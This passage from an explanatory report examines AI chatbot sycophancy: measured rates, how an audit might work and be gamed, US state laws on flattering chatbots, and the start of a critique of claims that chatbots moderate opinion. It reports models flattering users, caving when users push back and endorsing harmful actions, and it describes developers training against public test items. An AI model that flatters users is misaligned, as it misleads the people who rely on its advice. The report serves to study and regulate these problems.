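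A month after the Stanford study, Anthropic published *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which draws on about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic used a model to grade them and found sycophancy in 9% overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It then retrained its models with relationship advice in mind, and Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 in that area. These rates are not comparable with Stanford's, because Anthropic counted whole conversations, including those without a verdict, and looked for different behaviour, such as giving way under pressure or praising an idea more than it deserved.

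Other companies' models have not improved as steadily. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, using 350 prompts designed to provoke it. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, but models from the 2.5 generation did markedly worse. If competition were reducing flattery, the newest model should have beaten the oldest by more than 0.01 points, although both scores were already close to the minimum.

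Cheng and colleagues go too far when they write that developers "lack incentives to curb sycophancy". Companies have an incentive to avoid embarrassment, and Anthropic worked on the problem even though few of its customers were complaining about it. The paper's more cautious claim, that market forces alone are unlikely to be enough, fits the evidence better. In all the company work described here, the company chose the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough. Advertising may also give companies a stronger reason to keep people talking, as critics who compare chatbots with social media argue.

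### The steps of an audit

Cheng and colleagues suggest using "metrics such as those introduced here", so the study's own procedure shows roughly what an auditor would do.

1. Choose a set of prompts in which people describe something they have done or plan to do.
2. Put the prompts to the model and collect its replies.
3. Have a second model, the judge, classify each reply as approving, disapproving or giving no verdict.
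4. Calculate the action endorsement rate from the replies that give a verdict.
5. Compare this with the human baseline.
6. Decide how far above the baseline a model may go.

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 replies, of which 600 approve, 250 disapprove and 150 give no verdict. The auditor leaves out the 150, so the approval rate is 600 ÷ 850, or 71%. If people answering the same prompts approved 39% of the time, as they did on Stanford's advice questions, the model's rate is 32 percentage points higher than theirs.

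A regulator could, for example, cap the rate itself at 60%, or cap the gap between the model's rate and people's at 15 points. Either limit would have to allow for chance. With 850 verdicts, the margin of error on a rate of 71% is about three points, so the auditor could not say with confidence whether this model was above or below a cap of 70%.

The wording of the prompts can determine an audit's result. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a model on the same items with three kinds of prompt. On the topics where the model was prone to flattery, it agreed with the user's stance 93% of the time when the prompt set up a chat between casual friends. It agreed 5% of the time with no such framing, and 2% of the time when the prompt called it an expert giving an honest assessment. An auditor who used only neutral wording would have passed the model despite its flattery in casual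 chats.

As a precaution, an audit could ask each question in several wordings and publish the result for each. *SyPS* (2026) uses versions ranging from a neutral request to "I really need you to tell me that I am not the asshole here". Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that changing a pronoun or the tone in the Reddit scenarios can reverse a model's advice. Calacci therefore thinks the Stanford figures may be a minimum.

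An audit's result would also depend on which model judges the replies. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments on phrasing, two models judged the same replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently gave higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5. The institute found that the choice of judge affected the score far more than the topic did. A company that could pick its own judge could improve its result without changing the chatbot. A regulator would need to name the judge, check its scores against those of human readers, and use the same judge to measure the human baseline.

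### Why the excluded replies matter

The auditor in the worked example left out 15% of the replies, while the Stanford team left out most of theirs. For the typical (median) model, Cheng and colleagues based the rate on 885 of 3,027 replies (29%) for the advice questions and 1,432 of 6,560 (22%) for the problematic statements.

In the worked example, counting all 150 undecided replies as disapprovals would lower the rate to 60%, and counting them all as approvals would raise it to 75%. For a model with 885 verdicts and Stanford's average rate of 87%, the same calculation gives a range of 25% to 96%. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range shows how much the published rate depends on the replies that were left out.

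The exclusions also make it hard to tell what kind of leniency the study found. Readers can use the preprint's counts for the advice questions to compare all replies, including those without a verdict.

| Share of all replies | Explicit approval | Explicit disapproval | No explicit verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% |
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |

GPT-4o praised people's actions somewhat more often than human advisers did, but the much larger difference is that it almost never criticised them. Most of the gap between its endorsement rate of 91% and the advisers' 39% comes from this missing criticism. Readers who see only those two figures may wrongly conclude that it praised people constantly.

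This gives companies an easy way to pass. Suppose the developer of the earlier model, with 600 approvals and 250 disapprovals, trains it to help without comment in 400 of the cases where it used to approve. It now gives 200 approvals and 250 disapprovals, so its rate drops from 71% to 44%, only five points above people. Yet it criticises users no more often than before, and they might notice little difference, since people often read neutral replies as approval. An auditor could guard against this by publishing all three counts and asking people how they interpret a sample of the "neutral" replies.

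### Where an audit could fail

The Reddit posts in the study are public, with the forum's verdicts attached. A developer could train a model on those posts until it gave the right answers, without making it more candid about quarrels it had not seen. Auditors can keep their prompts secret and replace them regularly, but each new set would need fresh human answers, which would make audits slower and more expensive. Training against a known weakness can also bring real improvement. Anthropic aimed its retraining at relationship advice and found that sycophancy fell in other areas too.

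A model can also pass by disagreeing too much. On the study's Reddit posts, a chatbot that condemned everybody would match the forum's verdicts perfectly. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge disputes between the user and another party. GPT-4.1 normally favoured the user, but it became biased against the user when told not to be sycophantic. The same instruction made little difference to a small Qwen model, which still heavily favoured the user.

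False alarms are easier to measure in medicine, because doctors can say which questions are sound. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether models notice false assumptions in cancer patients' questions. Prompts urging caution raised accuracy to 80%, but the models then also reported false assumptions in 41% of the questions that physicians had confirmed contained none. An audit of personal advice needs a similar control, such as posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be at fault, and a limit on how often a model may blame them.

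Some measures of sycophancy would penalise good manners. *ELEPHANT* (2025) counts emotional validation, hedged or indirect language, and acceptance of the user's framing, as well as approval of the user's actions. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) took replies written by people and rewrote them using a method for showing that you are listening. Measures of this kind then flagged almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive. The authors attribute the rise in validation largely to their instruction to show listening first, a technique people use to disagree without causing a row. A regulator who wanted chatbots to be both kind and honest would do better with the narrower Stanford measure, which counts only approval of what the user did.

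Single-message tests also miss what happens when the user argues back. In Anthropic's data, sycophancy appeared in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Pushback was most common in relationship conversations, at 21% compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) also argues for longer tests, saying that real failures show most clearly when pressure builds over several turns. Huang's 25-turn experiments also support longer tests. Testing long conversations is feasible, since Anthropic has released Petri, a version of its automated audit tool, for anyone to use. But the results would be hard to compare with human behavior, because nobody has a similar record of how people respond when a friend presses them for 25 turns to agree that the friend was right.

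Audits before release also can't account for changes companies make to their products afterwards. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. One Sunday night in April 2025, it changed the model's behaviour within hours by rewriting the system prompt, without retraining. A company could use the same method to make a model more sycophantic the day after passing an audit. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, which a test that starts each conversation from nothing would not detect. Auditors would have to test the product people actually use, and repeat the test after significant changes or at random intervals.

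Someone also has to decide how much approval is too much, which is the hardest part of the proposal to settle by measurement. The human baseline of 39% is how often some people approved, which doesn't make it the right rate or mean that a model at 45% is doing harm. A pass mark would also hide differences of degree. When Keough had a judge model record both whether Gemini refused a request and how sycophantic the reply was, the yes-or-no verdict explained only 29% of the variation in the sycophancy scores.

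At present the companies set this limit themselves. Anthropic grades Claude against a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI instructs ChatGPT not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec. OpenAI has conceded that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users, and said it was looking for ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the chatbot's behaviour. If a government set the limit, it would in effect be deciding how often a chatbot should tell citizens that they have behaved badly, and many people who dislike flattering chatbots would object to that.

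On the present evidence, a requirement to publish results is easier to defend than a binding limit. If every company had to run the same test and release all three counts, outsiders could compare models and notice when one got worse, and officials would not have to set a numerical limit. Publication would also answer some of the questions Georgetown Law raised about the April 2025 update, such as how it scored on OpenAI's own measures and what threshold it had to meet. The case for a binding limit is stronger where the flattery harms someone other than the user, as with software that police use.

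### Ways to make chatbots flatter less

An audit can show that a model flatters too much, but the developer still has to change it. Cheng told the Mountain View Voice (2026) that making the model refuse personal questions would reduce the flattery, but nobody would enjoy using it, and the larger problem would remain unsolved. She is now working on what she called the "much harder" problem of reducing sycophancy while keeping the models useful.

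Retraining is the most thorough option. Cheng told O'Brien that companies might have to go back and change which answers their systems learn to prefer. Anthropic's work on relationship advice shows one way to do this. Its researchers studied how people push back when Claude disagrees with them, such as by criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial conversations around these patterns. The model wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude judged how well they followed the constitution. Judging replies against a written standard, instead of by how much a human rater likes them, keeps the rater's taste for agreement from feeding directly into the reward.

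To check the result, the researchers had the new model continue real conversations in which older versions had flattered the user. In one, a user asked whether their texts to someone were clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. Anthropic also used one of its own models as the grader, although staff checked a small sample by hand.

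Adding an instruction to the prompt takes far fewer resources, but the one most people would try first, telling the model not to be sycophantic, is among the least reliable. *SWAY* (2026) found that this instruction had little effect on some models and made others worse. It helped least when users sounded most certain, which is when models flatter most. Having the models work through a counterfactual before answering, with some examples to follow, brought sycophancy close to zero in most of them, but Claude Haiku overcorrected and began to disagree too readily with users who expressed firm views.

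The Stanford team's own, shorter suggestion is to tell a model to begin its reply with the words "wait a minute", which Stanford says makes it more critical. This probably works because a language model writes each word to fit the words before it, and people who write "wait a minute" usually go on to object. In *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) relate models' failure to challenge harmful beliefs to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics concerned with how people use language in context. In ordinary conversation, listeners let most of a speaker's assumptions pass, and a phrase like "wait a minute" signals that they are about to challenge one. The cancer questions show why a developer would still need to test the phrase with users who had done nothing wrong.

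More detailed evidence supports turning statements into questions. AISI began with 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as a set of statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy in response to the questions. Their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for the statements, and rose further when the user claimed to be convinced or wrote in the first person.

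The researchers then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. This worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when one model rewrote the statement and passed only the question to a second model, which removed any sign of how sure the user was. A developer could add this step without retraining a model, and users can do it themselves by asking "Is this true?" instead of saying "I'm convinced that this is true".

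It may do less for the advice that the Stanford team studied. People on r/AmITheAsshole already ask a question, and the models still sided with them half the time. The bias in those posts comes mainly from the poster's one-sided story, and rewording the last sentence doesn't add the other person's version. A suggestion from Cinoo Lee, one of the study's authors, fits this problem better. Lee told O'Brien that a chatbot could acknowledge how the user feels and then ask what the other person might be feeling, or tell the user to close the app and have the conversation in person. The exploratory finding that flattering replies rarely mentioned the other person gives this idea some support, but the team has not tested it as a remedy.

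User education would require the least from companies, and there is little evidence that it works. Cheng and colleagues suggest borrowing "inoculation" from research on misinformation, where people learn to recognise a manipulative technique before they meet it. But knowing that the advice came from an AI did not protect participants in their experiment. Jurafsky told Stanford that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. A warning about that effect might work better than a label saying "AI", though no one in this debate has shown that it does.

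*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of how users recognise sycophancy in ChatGPT and other models and how they counter it. The paper recommends teaching users and adapting a chatbot's behaviour to the situation rather than removing sycophancy altogether, because some vulnerable people value the emotional support. But people who post about a chatbot's flattery have already noticed it, so they are a poor guide to how well everyone else would cope.

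For now, Cheng advises against using AI as a substitute for people in personal matters. That is sensible for anyone who has a friend who will be frank with them. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned having sought other support, from family, friends, professionals or websites. Others told Claude they were asking it because they could not find or afford a professional.

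## What does the law already say about flattering chatbots?

Cheng and colleagues were nearly right to call sycophancy "currently unregulated". On 24 March 2026, two days before their article appeared, the governor of Washington state signed House Bill 2225, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2225* (2026). The law requires companies to stop certain chatbots from praising minors excessively. But it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, and its rule on praise doesn't cover adults, including people like the Stanford participants, whose mean age was 38.

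In *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, list 16 chatbot laws that states had enacted by late August. They mark only Washington's as dealing with sycophancy. Other laws cover flattery, if at all, only when it comes with something else, such as emotional dependence, deception or a risk of suicide.

### Washington's rule on praise

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) covers "AI companion chatbots", meaning systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user over several interactions. Its rule on praise requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship. The rule applies if the operator knows that a user is under 18 or if the chatbot is aimed at minors.

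The act lists eight of these techniques, including "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". Others include imitating a romantic partner, acting lonely or hurt when a child tries to leave, and encouraging children to keep things from their parents. OPB's *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (2026) quotes Governor Bob Ferguson on the risks to young people, speaking "as the father of teenage twins".

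A company that breaks these rules commits an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. Injured users can sue for their losses, and a court may increase the award up to threefold, capped at $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington’s New AI Companion Chatbot Law*.

Much of what the Stanford team measured would probably fall outside this rule even if the user were a child. The study counted approval of what someone had done, and a calmly worded sentence telling a teenager that it was understandable to lie to a friend is hardly praise. A company could also argue that its chatbot was not "designed" to flatter, because preference training can make a chatbot flattering without anyone intending it.

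A plaintiff would have a stronger case with evidence that the company knew flattery kept users coming back. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions by three former federal officials, asks whether a company has compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour to measure the effect on user growth, retention or paid subscriptions. The answer could provide such evidence.

Washington's law gives adults other protections. Operators must tell every user that the chatbot isn't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. They must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and publish how many users they referred to crisis services in the previous year.

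Notices that a chatbot isn't human are among the most common requirements in state laws. They probably won't weaken the effect of flattery, because labelling replies as AI made no detectable difference in the Stanford experiments. Legislators required the notices for other reasons, such as keeping users from mistaking a program for a person.

### California, New York, Oregon and Tennessee

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, became a model for several other states. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), operators must disclose that the chatbot isn't human, prepare for mental health crises, and protect minors by blocking sexual content and prompting breaks. California lacks Washington and Oregon's stronger prohibitions on manipulating users to keep them engaged, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

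Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science reviewed the whole field in August. Its report, *AI Chatbots* (2026), says that many advocacy groups withdrew support for the California bill after legislators made changes that industry wanted, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

New York acted before California. Its 2025 law requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that the companion isn't human. In both states, the rules apply to flattery mainly when it becomes dangerous, such as when a chatbot goes along with a user's talk of suicide.

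Oregon's SB 1546 comes closer to addressing flattery. It requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* also requires operators to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break.

Only users, not the attorney general, can enforce Oregon's law. They can sue for their losses or for a fixed $1,000, but they must first show a loss of money or property or some other actual injury, as Miller Nash's *Oregon’s New AI Companion Law* explains. Someone whose chatbot had talked them out of apologising to a sister would find it difficult to show such a loss or injury.

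Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in *Fortune* that Tennessee and Oregon have their own AI laws. The Tennessee law signed around that time concerned health care, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), and Gluck and Fryc list no chatbot law from the state.

The table compares the four main state laws with two Virginia bills that have not passed.

| Measure | Status | Closest rule to flattery | Whom that rule protects | Who can enforce it |
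|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S-3008C | Enacted 2025 | Response to suicidal thoughts | All users | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Response to suicidal thoughts | All users | Users |
| Washington HB 2225 | In force from January 2027 | Excessive praise | Minors | Users and attorney general |
| Oregon SB 1546 | In force from January 2027 | Simulated emotional dependence | Minors | Users |
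| Virginia HB 635 | Not passed | "Mirroring" at the expense of safety | Minors | Through the state's consumer protection law |
| Virginia SB 796 | Not passed | Emotional dependence | All users | Users and attorney general |

None of the four enacted laws could have cited the *Science* article, because all four legislatures passed them before it came out. Washington's legislature passed its bill on 11 March, and the bill's findings cite no research. Oregon's passed SB 1546 on 5 March, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026), although the governor signed it on 31 March, five days after the study appeared.

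California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah enacted five of the 16 laws on Gluck and Fryc's list in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). JCOTS cites the same tracker but gives 16 as the number for 2026 alone, apparently by counting those five again. Most of the 2026 laws came after the study. Nebraska was only the fourth state to enact one that year when it did so in mid-April, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

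### Which chatbots count as companions?

Several of these laws apply only to "companion" chatbots, but people mostly seek companionship from ordinary ones. JCOTS cites a British survey in which 79% of teenagers had used an AI companion, and their favourite was ChatGPT. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support chose a product marketed for companionship. JCOTS concludes that the distinction isn't meaningful for policy, because the risks come from technology and design features that all these chatbots share.

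According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026), California and Washington define a companion chatbot by what it can do, while Oregon defines it by how it behaves and allows more exceptions. Washington's definition seems broad enough to include a general chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. However, JCOTS warns that the long lists of exemptions in California's law and those modelled on it may let mainstream companies avoid regulation.

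### Virginia's two bills

Virginia's legislature considered two chatbot bills in 2026 and sent both to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study. One of them, HB 635, would bar minors from using companion chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or drug use, or of "prioritizing mirroring over user safety", in JCOTS's summary. Mirroring presumably means reflecting users' views and feelings back at them, which is close to sycophancy. Because the bill refers to what a chatbot is capable of, it could bar minors from any companion that might flatter them dangerously, even if it rarely did.

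HB 635 would also require companies to publish the findings of their safety tests. This brings it closer than most chatbot bills to the behavioural audits that Cheng and colleagues want, since JCOTS doesn't list audits among the provisions most of those bills share. But JCOTS doesn't mention a test for sycophancy or a requirement for outside testers in its summary.

SB 796 is broader. It covers chatbots that can hold an open-ended conversation and whose operators have at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. Operators would have to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and take steps to reduce the risk. They would also have 15 days to report to the attorney general any deaths, suicide attempts or severe injuries linked to a chatbot. Penalties could reach $50,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. The bill's title includes the word "Minors", but the bill contains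 no specific rules for them.

JCOTS recommends reintroducing legislation, and one of its options deals with flattery directly. Companies would have to provide "a default model with limited sycophancy" but could offer other versions to users who created an account. Unlike Washington's rule, this would protect adults too. JCOTS doesn't define "limited" or propose a way to measure it.

The commission acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It recommends acting anyway, because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies hold much of the information researchers need. Its note on sycophancy cites a 2025 paper led by Cheng, not the *Science* study.

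### What has the federal government done?

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. A White House executive order from December 2025 discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS says that several states concentrated on minors for that reason. The Stanford study found that flattery influences ordinary adults, whom the exception doesn't cover.

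In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national AI policy. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it would override the states' "patchwork" of rules if Congress adopted it. Until Congress does, the framework leaves state laws in place.

In the Washington Examiner article *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, Bryan Rotella, a lawyer who advises on AI policy, used the Stanford study to criticise the framework. Rotella welcomed its child safety provisions but objected that its liability section protects developers and not the people who take chatbots' advice. One example was a gaming executive who wanted to avoid a payout of $250 million or more. Lawyers warned that the executive's plan would bring lawsuits, a chatbot gave step-by-step instructions, and a Delaware court later found a breach of contract.

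Rotella proposes giving companies legal protection only if they warn users, before a conversation starts, that the chatbot isn't a licensed professional. The warning would tell people more than an "AI" label does, but that label's failure in the Stanford experiments is a reason to test the warning before relying on it.

Several federal bills were under consideration in August:

- **KIDS Act:** The House has passed this bill, which would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, give minors information about crisis services and remind them to take breaks after three hours.
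- **GUARD Act:** This would ban minors from using AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages.
- **SAFE BOTs Act:** This would require similar disclosures and break reminders for minors, order a four-year study of chatbots and mental health, and block state laws on the same matters.
- **CHATBOT Act:** A Senate committee has approved this bill. JCOTS describes it as a ban on advertising that implies a chatbot holds a professional licence, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) giving guidance on how to comply.

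According to JCOTS's summaries, none of these bills contains a rule on flattery. If Congress passed a similar law that overrode state laws, it could remove Washington's rule on praise without replacing it.

### Can older laws reach flattery?

Consumer protection laws ban unfair and deceptive practices in general, and they protect adults as well as children. State officials have begun to use them against chatbot companies, though so far mainly over addictive design and false claims of expertise.

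In August 2025 the attorney general of Texas began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had misled people by marketing chatbots as mental health tools. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its deceptive, addictive design hooks minors. In June, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of promoting ChatGPT in a way that led consumers to believe it had clinical expertise. Pennsylvania's medical board has also sued Character.AI, over a chatbot that presented itself as a psychiatrist.

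A state could similarly argue that a chatbot deceives users when it presents automatic approval as impartial advice. Participants in the Stanford study rated the flattering and critical chatbots about equally objective, which would help such a case. But a company would probably answer that it never promised impartial advice on personal disputes, and the state would still need to show that the flattery was legally deceptive or unfair.

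In August 2025, 44 attorneys general jointly wrote to AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about children's safety. They cited psychiatric crises and deaths and demanded safeguards.

The technology brief that the National Association of Attorneys General published a year later carries less weight. It is a news roundup written in the first person by one staff member, Faisal Sheikh, and not a joint position of the attorneys general. Sheikh summarises the Stanford study, calling sycophancy "a feature and not a bug" in the heading, and mentions the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that it is a design decision. He doesn't recommend any enforcement or legislation in this item.

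The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, six months before the study. It ordered companies including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Character.AI to explain how they evaluated safety, limited harm to children and warned users and parents. The inquiry could uncover evidence about flattery, but it creates no new duty to reduce it. JCOTS's list of chatbot cases, compiled in August 2026, includes none brought by the FTC.

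The European Union's AI Act contains a general ban on systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It covers adults, but the threshold is high. A half-point fall in someone's willingness to apologise would probably not meet it, but encouraging a delusion might. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported that EU negotiators agreed in spring 2026 to simplify parts of the act.

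### Objections to regulating flattery

Free speech may be the hardest objection to answer in the United States. Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes and whether it gives users a right to read that writing. JCOTS thought it was too early to say whether anyone would challenge the state laws on these grounds.

The commission's general advice is to regulate design features instead of content. This works for a break reminder or an easy way to close an account, which are the same whatever the conversation is about. It's less convincing for flattery, because nobody can identify flattery without reading what the chatbot wrote. A limit on how often a chatbot may approve of its users would also restrict approval but not criticism, and American courts are especially wary of rules that favour one viewpoint.

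JCOTS's proposed default is easier to defend, since adults who wanted a more flattering chatbot could still choose one. But many people might do so, which is also a drawback of OpenAI's optional personalities.

Critics also say the rules are too vague to follow. *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), a comment that the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, submitted to legislators in February, objected that the bill did not define "excessive praise", a phrase the legislature kept. It predicted that courts would have to argue about tone, context and intent, and that cautious companies would block harmless conversations. The foundation preferred requirements that anyone can check, such as telling users that the chatbot isn't human.

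The foundation has a point, because a company can easily confirm that a notice appears every three hours, while nobody has said how many compliments to a 15-year-old are too many. But the law requires only "reasonable measures", so one gushing reply shouldn't be enough to make a company liable. Regulators could also name a test, such as the audit the Stanford team proposed. The checkable rules the foundation prefers, however, wouldn't limit flattery.

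The right amount of agreement also varies from person to person. JCOTS accepts that a warm, affirming chatbot can help some people reflect on their lives, while the same tone may confirm someone else's false beliefs. A single limit would therefore be too strict for some users and too lenient for others.

Businesses also complain about conflicting state laws. Gluck and Fryc were tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, which defined "chatbot" in widely different ways. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a "rapidly emerging patchwork" of laws that in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness".

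State rules conflict less than the number of bills suggests. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, call the laws that 11 states had passed by June "broadly similar", and JCOTS names seven states that modelled their proposals on California's. A company can often satisfy several states by following the strictest rule, for example by reminding minors every hour instead of every three hours. Rules on flattery could conflict more if each state chose its own test, because the same chatbot might pass in one state and fail in another.

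States may also struggle to enforce the laws they have passed. JCOTS notes that attorneys general are often short of staff and money, and that vague terms such as "reasonable efforts" are likely to stay vague without a technical agency to clarify them. Virginia has no agency with the expertise to oversee an AI law. Checking for a notice takes little expertise, but deciding whether a chatbot praised children too much would require access to the model, a suitable test and someone able to interpret the results.

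## Do chatbots push people towards mainstream views, as the Financial Times argued?

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, argued that social media favours radical and anti-establishment opinions, whereas chatbots draw people towards moderate positions and the views of experts. His column, "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite", came out on 28 March 2026, two days after the Stanford study. The newspaper followed it with a video in April, when most of the replies to the column also appeared.

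Burn-Murdoch's analysis is fair evidence that chatbots' answers on politics are more centrist than the opinions of many people who might ask. It is much weaker evidence that those people then change their minds, because he assumed a shift in opinion instead of measuring one.

### Where the idea came from

The column developed an argument that the British philosopher Dan Williams had made on 3 March in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". Williams was building on *Pro-social media*, an essay by the former Vox journalist Dylan Matthews. *Pro-social media* divides communication technologies into diverging and converging ones. A diverging technology gives people more varied accounts of the world, as the printing press did in 16th-century Europe. A converging one gives everybody much the same account, as American television did in the mid-1960s, when three networks' newscasts were on 90% of the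 sets in use at the dinner hour.

Matthews thinks chatbots are converging, because a chatbot behaves basically the same for everyone until a user gives it context. The essay's main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 a US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. Users of X, Musk's social network, asked Grok whether the video showed this, and Grok contradicted him. Matthews says that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

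Williams added that chatbots converge on expert opinion. He calls them a "technocratising force", in a passage that Roper (2026) quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* Language Log traced the word to the March essay, but it must be slightly older, because Matthews was already quoting Williams's use of it.

Williams gives several reasons why a chatbot might succeed where human experts have failed, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. It can answer people's odd questions, it doesn't get tired or annoyed, and it doesn't threaten anyone's status. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) explains that people who give way to an expert in front of others may feel that they have admitted to being less intelligent, but conceding a point to a chatbot in private involves no such loss of status. Williams also argues that AI companies have commercial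 reasons to build accurate systems.

He calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says his own heavy use of chatbots is the main reason he believes it, Hvylya reports. He expects an effect only "at the margin", since most people pay little attention to politics. He also thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in how people get their information.

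Some evidence supports the claim that chatbots converge. Vox describes a study of more than 1.6 million requests in which people on X asked Grok or Perplexity, a rival chatbot, to check a fact. The two agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a small fraction. When the researchers used Grok through its developer interface, it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But fact-checks usually have a right answer, unlike many political questions. Burn-Murdoch tried to answer the separate question of whether chatbots also pull people together on taxes or immigration.

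His column opens by saying that the printing press and TikTok widened the range of voices, while radio and television narrowed it. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the British political blog From Arse to Elbow, objects that early presses were expensive and the state soon controlled them, and that amateurs were broadcasting by radio in the 1920s. It concludes that existing powers absorb each new medium, so the technology alone doesn't determine whose voices people hear. That seems right, and it means we can't predict much about chatbots from this history.

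### How Burn-Murdoch tested it

Burn-Murdoch's data on public opinion came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist and start-up founder, describes the rest of the method in a critical reply for UnHerd:

1. Burn-Murdoch created simulated users, each of them a language model playing the part of a person. He used the survey data to tell half of them what they believed, and gave the other half no such instructions.
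2. The simulated users discussed a range of political subjects with well-known chatbots.
3. He took each simulated user's initial opinion and the chatbot's reply and averaged them, giving the user's opinion a weight of 80% and the reply a weight of 20%.

The weighted average served as an estimate of what the user would think after the conversation.

Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, which pushed most people to the right but conservative hardliners towards the centre. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided conversations towards the centre-left by similar amounts, which pushed most people slightly to the left but moderated those on the far left. Burn-Murdoch concluded that all of the chatbots "nudge people away from the most extreme positions", and said that this held after allowing for sycophancy.

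He also looked at conspiracy theories, such as that elections are rigged and that vaccines cause autism. People who post on social media believe these theories more often than the population as a whole, but the chatbots almost never endorsed them. This is probably the column's most reliable result, because it concerns only what chatbots write and doesn't depend on the weighting.

MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?*, a summary for the marketing trade, says chatbots' default answers resemble the political consensus partly because their training data draws heavily on sources such as Wikipedia. It also quotes an X user complaining that the supposedly right-wing Grok refused to acknowledge an "ongoing White erasure problem". Such complaints are anecdotes, but they suggest that some people on the far right have noticed the same pattern as Burn-Murdoch.

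### What the 80/20 rule can show

The rule is simple enough to work through by hand:

estimated opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's reply

Suppose a scale runs from −10 on the far left to 10 on the far right. The table shows what the rule gives for several conversations.

| User's opinion | Chatbot's reply | Estimated opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 9.2 |
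| 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| −9 | 2 | −6.8 |

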